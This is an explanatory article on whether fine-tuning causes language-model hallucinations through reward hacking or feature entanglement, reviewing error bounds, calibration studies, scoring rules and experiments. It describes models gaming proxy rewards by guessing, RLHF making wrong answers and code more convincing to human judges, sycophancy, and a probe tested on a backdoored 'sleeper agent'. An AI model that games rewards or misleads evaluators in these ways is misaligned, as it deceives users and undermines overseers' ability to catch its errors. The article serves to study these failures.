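# Reward hacking and feature entanglement as causes of hallucination in fine-tuned language models

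## What hallucination is and where fine-tuning comes in

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. For example, a chatbot hallucinates when it gives the wrong title for a real person's doctoral thesis, with a university and a year attached. Developers build a chatbot by first pretraining a neural network on a very large body of text, then fine-tuning it (also called post-training) into an assistant that answers questions. Two explanations trace hallucinations to fine-tuning. One is reward hacking, in which training rewards answers that look right, so the model learns to produce them whether or not it has the knowledge. The other is feature entanglement, in which the model's internal representations of different things overlap, so training that changes one fact or behaviour disturbs others. Judging either explanation requires knowing how many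 errors a model makes before any fine-tuning, and how training it only to imitate example answers would affect it.

Definitions of hallucination vary in breadth. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict the world or cannot be verified, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions, a supplied text or the rest of the answer. A model that credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone makes a factuality error. It makes a faithfulness error if it summarises an article that places the Nile's source in the Great Lakes region and moves the source to a mountain range. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses a single broad definition that also includes logical contradictions. The dispute over fine-tuning mostly concerns factuality.

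### One wrong birthday, three possible causes

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The model may never have learned the date, because it was missing from the training text or appeared there too rarely. In that case, no rewording of the question will recover it. Or the pretrained model may have learned the date and fine-tuning damaged it, which one could check by asking the pretrained model the same question. Or the fine-tuned model may still store the date but output something else, in which case a different prompt or a reading of its internal state would recover it. A wrong answer looks the same in all three cases. The scatter of DeepSeek's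 answers is weak evidence that it never learned the date, since a model with a stored date would tend to repeat it.

Ignorance explains why the date was wrong, but not why the model gave a date when the prompt had invited it to decline. A model that lacks a fact could abstain, by saying that it does not know, or hedge. A wrong answer with no sign of doubt is a confident error, and a full explanation must cover both why the model lacked the knowledge and why it showed no doubt. A theory of fine-tuning may explain only one of these.

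### How often current models do it

Published rates mix the two in different proportions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a factual recall benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, defines its hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 is wrong on 10% of the questions, but its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The lowest hallucination rates in October 2026 were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly.

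When the benchmark first appeared in November 2025, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis (2025) reported was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The firm has since removed the questions that had become too easy, so the 2025 and 2026 rates are not directly comparable. A low rate also does not imply knowledge. In an earlier edition of the 2026 table, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined or only partly answered nearly every question it did not get right.

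The developers' own reports measure other things. Anthropic found that, on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers, for a slightly lower net score. A model can therefore make more errors without knowing less, because it attempts more questions. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran real conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and counted how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the absolute error rates are far higher than in ordinary use. Because the conversations were chosen for earlier models' errors, the test also favors a newer model that simply fails on different questions.

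All of these figures are for finished products. Measuring how much fine-tuning contributes would require comparing the same model's errors at each stage of training.

### What each stage of training optimises

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage. Training lowers a loss called cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The text itself supplies the correct token, so pretraining involves no grading and no reward.

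Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss on different text. People or another model write instructions paired with good responses, and the network learns to predict the responses. Huang and colleagues describe the purpose as closing the gap between completing text and doing what a user asked. SFT doesn't use a reward either. Its loss depends only on how closely the network matches the example, so the network learns from false examples just as it does from true ones.

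Preference training starts from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the response they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model and instead raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It still has an implicit reward, defined by the language model's own probabilities.

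Reinforcement learning can also replace human preferences with an automatic check, such as whether the final number matches the answer key or the program passes its tests. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning; OpenAI uses it to train its models to produce a long chain of thought before they reply. A score from either a reward model or an answer key is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designers want. Reward hacking means gaining that score while doing worse at what the designers want. It can therefore arise in preference training and in reinforcement learning, but an error already present after SFT must have another cause.

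### The errors that pretraining leaves behind

Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the errors of a pretrained model, even one whose training text contains no falsehoods. They divide all plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and write err for the probability that the model generates a member of E. Then they set up an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a string, drawn half the time from the true training distribution and half the time uniformly from the errors, and must tell which it is. Any language model can serve as this classifier: it calls a string valid if it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the rate at which this classifier goes wrong, then

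err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

This is because every false string that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E| under the model, so the model must generate such strings at least as often as they turn up among the uniformly drawn errors. The model gives very little probability to each true string that the classifier rejects, and the probability missing there goes to errors, apart from two correction terms. The first, |V|/|E|, is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The second, δ, measures miscalibration at one threshold. It is the gap between the total probability of the accepted strings under the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

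Pretraining tends to make δ small. If we multiply the probabilities of all accepted strings by a factor s and renormalise, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to s, at s = 1, has magnitude δ. If δ were large, this simple rescaling could lower the loss, and training would already have made that change.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern helps, the bound becomes more concrete. Alan Turing showed that the share of a sample that appears exactly once can be used to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, a similar share of the facts one might ask about do not occur at all, and the model can only guess or abstain on those. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than this singleton rate minus δ and two corrections, 2/|E| and (35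 + 6 ln N)/√N, for N training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, |E| = 364 wrong dates and N = one billion, the corrections total about one percentage point, so a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly 19%. They also show that an efficient algorithm can come close to this bound.

The theorem is considerably idealised, since it assumes that each fact has a single correct wording and that correct answers are independent of one another. Real pretraining adds errors that the singleton rate misses, such as falsehoods copied from the text or failures of the network itself. As an example of the latter, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while the same company's reasoning model R1 counts letters reliably. The floor also applies only to base models. A system that answers a fixed list of questions from a lookup table and otherwise replies "I don't know"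 never hallucinates, and post-training could in principle move a model in that direction. Kalai and colleagues attribute post-training's failure to go further to benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. The theorem therefore provides a starting level of error, and only errors beyond what the same network would have produced before fine-tuning count as an effect of fine-tuning.

### Calibration before and after post-training

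A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a probability of 0.9, and 45 of those (75%) are right, so it is overconfident by 0.15 on that group. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.5, and 20 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated on that group. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between probability and accuracy, weighted by group size: 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

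Real gaps between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be much wider. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports results on questions from the US medical licensing examination. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while the older GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

A calibrated model can still hallucinate. A model that has never seen a person's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. But if it prints one date without comment, the reader gets a confident answer that is almost certainly wrong. The model does not learn to state its uncertainty in words unless something in training teaches it to.

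The best-known observation on post-training is in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which found that the pretrained model's probabilities closely tracked its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but did so less well after reinforcement learning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on six newer open models. It tested the base and post-trained versions of each model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The post-trained versions were tested both with and without the chat format that marks who is speaking. The calibration errors were as follows.

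| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training raised calibration error by 13.1 percentage points and accuracy by 3.7, and the chat format added another 2.7 and 1.1 points. The models answered slightly more questions correctly, but their probabilities became a worse guide to which answers were correct. With a plain prompt, calibration error rose by about 2 points for the larger Llama and 32 for the smaller Gemma, so the increase depends a good deal on the model and how its developer post-trained it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each model the same answer twice,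 once as its own reply and once as the user's suggestion. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, depending on how they elicited the confidence.

Since the post-trained versions combine several stages, the table cannot show which stage did the harm. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the stages for one family built on the model Mistral-7B. The base model and the version after SFT are better calibrated than the version after SFT and DPO, which is significantly miscalibrated. The proposed reason is that cross-entropy is a proper loss, which a model minimises by giving each outcome its true probability, and the DPO objective is not. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), SFT restored calibration in a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, with an average error of 0.034, but the training included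 exercises in which the model judged its own answers, so this is not a test of ordinary SFT. Both results place the loss of calibration at the stages that involve a reward. They cover only two small models, though, and a shift in a model's probabilities does not necessarily lead it to produce false statements.

### Features and how researchers read them

The feature entanglement explanation concerns what happens inside the network. At each layer, the network represents its input as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a property represented in the activations, such as "this text is in French" or "this name is familiar". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in this space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. A network seems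 to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. If two of them have a cosine of 0.3, a training update that moves the activations one unit along one direction also moves the reading on the other by 0.3. Damage caused by this overlap is called interference. To find a direction, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from the activations alone, such as whether the coming answer will be right. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds candidate features without labels, by learning to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Neither tool is enough to show that the model uses a feature, because a property that a probe can detect may have no effect on what the model writes.

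### Behaviour cloning, the simpler rival

In a 2023 lecture at Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman gave an account of confident errors that involves neither a reward nor overlapping features. SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, in which a network is trained to imitate answers by people who had the relevant knowledge or had looked it up. When the network has that knowledge too, it learns to report it. When it doesn't, the example answer still contains a specific date or name, and the network can lower its loss in two ways. It can memorise that one fact, or it can learn more generally to give definite, fluent answers to questions of that form. The general pattern lowers the loss over thousands of examples, and the network goes on to apply it to questions on which it has no knowledge. Conversely, examples of "I don't know" on questions that the network could have answered teach it to withhold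 knowledge it has.

The calibration results above do not refute this. A model may keep well-calibrated probabilities through SFT and still learn to state its best guess without hedging, because the training examples contained no hedges.

Behaviour cloning makes it harder to establish either reward hacking or feature entanglement as a cause of hallucination. Confident errors in a chatbot trained with RLHF are no evidence of reward hacking if the SFT version made the same errors at the same rate. The errors have to increase or change in kind once training uses a reward. Evidence for feature entanglement has to show that the network lost facts it once had, since behaviour cloning would mainly cause errors on facts it never had. The existing evidence is often ambiguous on this point. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered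 the rate of hallucination and later raised it. The rise could have occurred because the network was learning to bluff or because the new facts were overwriting old ones.

The source of the example answers also matters, as we would expect if imitation were the problem. In *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuning a small Qwen3 model on the original worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, cut its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions the model had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. These are errors in reasoning, not factual recall, but neither run used a reward in its loss.

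## Reward hacking as an explanation of confident errors

Behaviour cloning can produce confident errors without any reward, so reward hacking adds to them only if training on a score makes unsupported answers more common than imitation alone would.

### When a proxy reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They write π for a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every action in every situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. J(π) is the reward that the policy can expect to earn. A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

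J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

Suppose a grader gives an answer one point for each source it cites and never looks the sources up. The designers value a real source at 1 and an invented one at −1. A policy that cites two real sources per answer scores 2 on both measures. A policy that adds three invented sources to those two scores 5 with the grader but −1 by the designers' measure, so the two rewards are hackable. If the grader checked that each source existed, inventing sources would no longer raise the score, but a policy could still pad its answers with real sources irrelevant to the question.

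A proxy reward can leave something out and still be safe if the range of policies is narrow enough. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would be better off with those two clean. Even the safe proxy fails once the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic on a random half of days earns an average of 0.5 on both measures, while cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and 1 for the owner, so the policy that is worse for the owner scores higher on the proxy.

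Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does. The simplest version of the proof takes one policy that is best on both the proxy and the true reward and one that is worst on both, and mixes them by following the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy ties with some mixture on the proxy and with some mixture on the true reward. If those two mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one measure and lower on the other, so the proxy is hackable.

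Language models sample their tokens, so almost any score used in post-training is hackable in this sense. Hackability alone is therefore weak evidence of hacking, and Skalse and colleagues call it "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also say their definition may be too strict, because it counts elaborate behaviours that training would probably never discover.

Laidlaw and others proposed a narrower definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They require the proxy to be reasonable to begin with. A model trained on the exact negative of the true reward would get worse, but few people would call that hacking, because nobody would mistake that score for a sensible proxy. They also require a threshold of true reward, below which hacking has occurred. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the definition, the proxy must correlate with the true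 reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a chatbot, the natural reference policy is the model after SFT.

### A score that gives abstention nothing

A training signal can favour unsupported answers because of the scoring rule, what a reward model has learned, or the human judgements used to train the reward model. The scoring rule is the easiest of these to analyse. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, where an automatic checker typically returns a pass or a fail. An "I don't know" fails the check, just as a wrong answer does.

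Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, analyze a scoring rule that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this rule, a model whose best answer has probability p of being right has an expected score of p if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero, which is always the case if the question has a right answer among a finite number of plausible ones.

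A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and an abstention still earns 0, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. A guess at 60% confidence is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and a guess at 80% is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. The table gives the expected value of a guess under four penalties.

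| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

A rule that gives t points for abstaining and none for an error creates the same incentive, because it only shifts and rescales the scores. Anthropic has used a net score that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which corresponds to t = 0.5.

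The choice of scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly, got 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and got 76.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would reverse the order.

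Most influential benchmarks use the rule that favours o4-mini. Of the ten that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. An unhelpful response earns 3 or 4, while a fair response containing hallucinations can earn 5 or 6.

The argument's main weakness is that a benchmark is not a training reward. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use benchmark scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms, so the scores shape the model even when they are not used to compute gradients. This is plausible, but they do not measure the size of the effect. The argument applies more directly when developers use a pass-or-fail check as the reward.

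### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since these would easily outweigh a separate hallucination test. Each question would state its own scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. In their 2025 paper, the instruction is to answer only if confidence exceeds a threshold t, and it includes the points for a right answer, an error and an abstention. Some human exams work this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for a model answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold, at every threshold. An examiner can check this by counting right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability.

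The 2026 paper tests whether the change would encourage developers to adopt a technique that reduces errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The technique was applied to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. With no rule stated, it cut errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini and from 0.49 to 0.36 for Grok. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the technique raised the score of every model, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini and from 0.22 to 0.26 for Grok.

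It also raised the scores slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but in that case Kalai and colleagues used a different technique, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. That gain is therefore not evidence about whether accuracy discourages abstention.

Stating the rule changed the models' behavior. At a penalty of 1, Grok's score without the technique was 0.02 when the question did not mention the penalty and 0.22 when it did. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question. Either training had given them a habit of guessing that one instruction could not undo, or they could not tell how likely they were to be wrong. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody retrained a model under the new rule.

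Kalai and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could adjust well to stated thresholds in a test and still guess confidently in ordinary use. A test without a stated threshold could usefully measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be. Scoring every response as right, wrong or abstaining also has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess".

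In response to a different objection, Kalai and colleagues argue that better models with web search will still need to abstain because some questions have no findable answer. They add that an accuracy score still rewards a guess when the search returns nothing useful.

Preference training has also worked better against hallucination than the scoring argument alone would suggest. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced hallucinations, particularly common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. These results narrow the reward-hacking explanation but do not refute it, because preference training can stop a model from repeating a well-known falsehood and still encourage it to guess an obscure date.

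### Reward models and human raters

Preference training has no answer key. According to Liu and colleagues, developers commonly train a reward model R with the Bradley–Terry loss,

−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in reward into a probability that the rater prefers one response to the other. Because the loss depends only on differences, it assigns no fixed value to an abstention. What an "I don't know" earns depends on how often raters preferred it to the alternatives.

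Suppose raters choose a confident answer over a hedged one in 60% of pairs that are otherwise alike. A reward model that fits these choices gives the confident answer a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the model cannot distinguish true answers from invented ones, it gives confident invented answers the same bonus.

Reinforcement learning can then amplify this mild preference. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) gives the usual RLHF objective as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, which measures how far training has moved the model's probabilities. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of a confident answer over a hedged one by e^(0.41/β). With β = 1 the factor is 1.5, so a model that was confident half the time becomes confident 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference. With β = 0.1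 the factor is about 58, and the same model becomes confident 98% of the time.

In a survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues list authoritative tone and formatting among the traits that RLHF exploits in this way. The calculation shows how that could happen, but researchers have to measure a particular reward model to find out whether it has such a bias.

Sometimes the human judgements are wrong. A rater who sees two birth dates for an obscure person and cannot check them can only guess which is true. The rater may also prefer either date to an answer that admits not knowing. A reward model that reproduced these choices perfectly would reproduce the mistakes, and more comparisons of the same kind would not correct them. More data could help if the raters had judged correctly but the reward model had learned the wrong cue.

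Replacing the raters with another language model does not remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues note that such judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

### The argument premise by premise

The reward hacking explanation depends on four premises:

1. The training signal scores some unsupported answers above an abstention.
2. Optimisation finds those answers and makes them more frequent.
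3. By the designers' own aim, those answers are worse than abstaining.
4. Without the flaw in the signal, the same model would make fewer such errors.

Arithmetic is enough to show that an accuracy score favours unsupported answers. Finding out whether a reward model or a group of raters also favours them requires an experiment, such as giving them pairs of answers that differ only in confidence.

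Whether optimisation finds those answers has to be tested in each case. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which Pan and others hand-built flawed proxies for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some published cases, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward fell sharply while the proxy kept rising. Optimisation should find bluffing easily, since a model already bluffs after SFT.

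Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries and that earns a reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and a model abstains in half of its attempts at a question and guesses in the other half, with a 10% chance of being right. Guesses earn 0.1 on average, while the average over all attempts is 0.05, so an algorithm that compares each attempt with the overall average will shift the model towards guessing. If the question is about an unknown birthday, with one chance in 365, even 16 guesses will include a right one only about 4% of the time. Otherwise every attempt earns 0 and the model learns nothing about whether to guess. Rewarding accuracy therefore encourages guessing most on questions where the model has partial knowledge. If it also leads the model to give confident answers about facts it has never seen, the habit must have spread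 from other questions.

The claim that unsupported answers are worse than abstaining is conceptual, because it concerns what the designers want. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it doesn't assign numbers to these outcomes. The size of the penalty for errors can determine whether a change in behavior counts as reward hacking. Suppose that after SFT a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 30, and that after reinforcement learning it answers everything, with 58 right and 42 wrong. If a correct answer adds 1 point and an error subtracts 1, its true score falls from 30 to 16, which would count as reward hacking by the threshold of Laidlaw and others. If an error subtracts only 0.3, the score rises from 44 to 45.4, which would not count.

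Their definition also needs a limit on which policies to consider. If every conceivable policy were included, the one that maximises accuracy would answer every question correctly and never hallucinate, so accuracy would not be hackable. Guessing is the best strategy only for a model with gaps in its knowledge.

The causal claim depends on the premise about removing the flaw. Only an experiment can support that premise, because SFT may already have taught the model to guess. The direct test is to train copies of one model under different rewards and compare their errors. Relevant evidence comes from experiments that alter the reward and from a pre-registered study of fabricated citations.

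### What counts as hacking

Someone could accept all four premises and still object to the word "hacking". If the scoring rule rewards guessing, a model that guesses is following the rule, like a sensible student who guesses in an exam that gives no marks for blanks. On this view, the fault is misspecification, a mistake by whoever wrote the rule. That seems quite different from a standard example of reward hacking, in which a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups and ignored the race, something its designers had not foreseen.

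Wang and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from reward hacking, which largely answers the objection. A reward is misspecified if it does not rank outputs as the true objective does. Hacking occurs when optimisation shifts the model towards outputs that score well but serve the true objective less. None of the formal definitions requires the result to be surprising or the model to intend it. Guessing under an accuracy score can therefore count as hacking if it lowers the true reward.

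The term "reward hacking" is harder to apply to SFT, because SFT has no reward to hack. Skalse and colleagues list imitation learning among the alternatives to optimising a reward. In a narrow sense, then, reward hacking requires a process that searches for policies with higher reward. Reinforcement learning does this, as does DPO, which has an implicit reward. A developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that scores best on a leaderboard arguably does it too, since Skalse and colleagues count any search that tends to move towards policies with higher proxy reward as optimisation.

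Broadly defined, reward hacking covers any training signal that departs from the designers' aim. This definition would include SFT on confident human answers and also pretraining, whose loss already leaves errors on facts that the text mentions only once. In each case, the model does well on its training objective and still states falsehoods. But the broad definition would apply to nearly every error a trained model makes, so hardly any observation could count against it. The narrow definition is testable because it implies that confident errors should increase when training on a reward begins and decrease when developers correct that reward.

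### Sycophancy, instruction-following and deception

Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, is one of several other behaviours that can produce the same false sentence. Wang and colleagues class it as a form of reward hacking because raters and reward models may favour agreement, so sycophancy and bluffing can share a cause. But a sycophantic answer depends on what the user suggests. If the user suggests that a scientist was born in May, a sycophantic model will tend to say May, and it will change its answer if the user suggests June. A model that is only bluffing gives a date even when the user has suggested nothing.

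Instruction-following can also increase errors without any change in training. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. A prompt can also encourage guessing less obviously, for example by requesting ten references on a subject where the model knows only six. Before attributing an error to the reward, a researcher has to check that the prompt did not require an answer, and ideally that it allowed the model to decline.

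Strategic deception requires a model to internally represent its answer as false or doubtful and give it in order to mislead someone. Reward hacking requires only that training made high-scoring answers more frequent, and a model can guess without aiming to mislead anyone. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that shortcuts learned in training can generalise into deception and the gaming of oversight, so reward hacking may sometimes lead to strategic deception. But a wrong birthday is poor evidence of deception, because the model may not know the correct date.

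## What happens to errors when the training reward changes

Researchers have looked for reward hacking by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning, and by training copies of one model under different rewards. The before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence because supervised fine-tuning alone might have had the same effect.

### Wrong answers that convince human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how well people spot a model's errors before and after RLHF. In the reading task, QuALITY, the model saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, APPS, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 per problem on average). The model could not abstain in either task. The reading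 model was a Llama 2 and the programming model was a DeepSeek-Coder, each with 7 billion parameters.

Each model went through SFT and then reinforcement learning. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in this kind of task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. For the programming task, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest official tests. This roughly imitates human checking, since people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program.

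Thirty-five judges then had three minutes to assess each reading answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten programming students had ten minutes to assess each program and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. In the table, the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

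| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely rose in any of the three runs. After training with the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the run, made more errors when judging the retrained model, so a few gullible judges cannot explain the result.

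The reading model already made up supporting evidence before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the made-up evidence fitted its answers better, and its arguments were less likely to change position partway through. In one programming problem, the retrained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program.

RLHF therefore made wrong answers more persuasive without making them more frequent. Whether that is reward hacking under Skalse and colleagues' definition depends on the true reward. It isn't if the designers care only about accuracy, because accuracy did not fall, but it is if they also want users to be able to notice errors.

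Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with correctness itself as the reward and had judges assess 160 of the questions again. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. In programming, where the judges also became better calibrated, this is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the persuasive errors. The reading result is harder to interpret because the correctness reward ignored the argument, so the model never learned to argue well. Judges often marked themselves unsure, and the smaller rise in false positives may simply reflect the model's poor explanations.

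In their last experiment, Wen and colleagues looked for signs of deception in the model's activations. Other researchers had built a probe from the difference between a model's activations when it answers yes and no to "Are you a helpful AI?" They tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears. The probe separated the flawed programs from the sound ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3%, where guessing would score 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF, even after Wen and colleagues tuned it. The probe's success on deliberately planted deception therefore did not carry over to the misleading answers that ordinary RLHF produces. The models may have had no internal signal that their answers were wrong, or they may have had one that this probe could not detect.

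### Refusals disappear after training on solvable problems

The models in Wen and colleagues' study had to answer, so the study could not test whether a reward discourages abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, using four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all solvable. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer, but they rewarded only correct answers.

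They then tested the models on problems with no answer. One of these describes a set of consecutive positive integers, from which someone erases a number, and gives the average of the rest. It leaves out the original problem's statement that the set begins with 1, so many sets fit the average. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to answer 30% of 600 unanswerable word problems before reinforcement learning and 8% after it. Any definite answer to these problems is an error, so its error rate rose from 70% to 92%. The other three models refused 1% or fewer after training.

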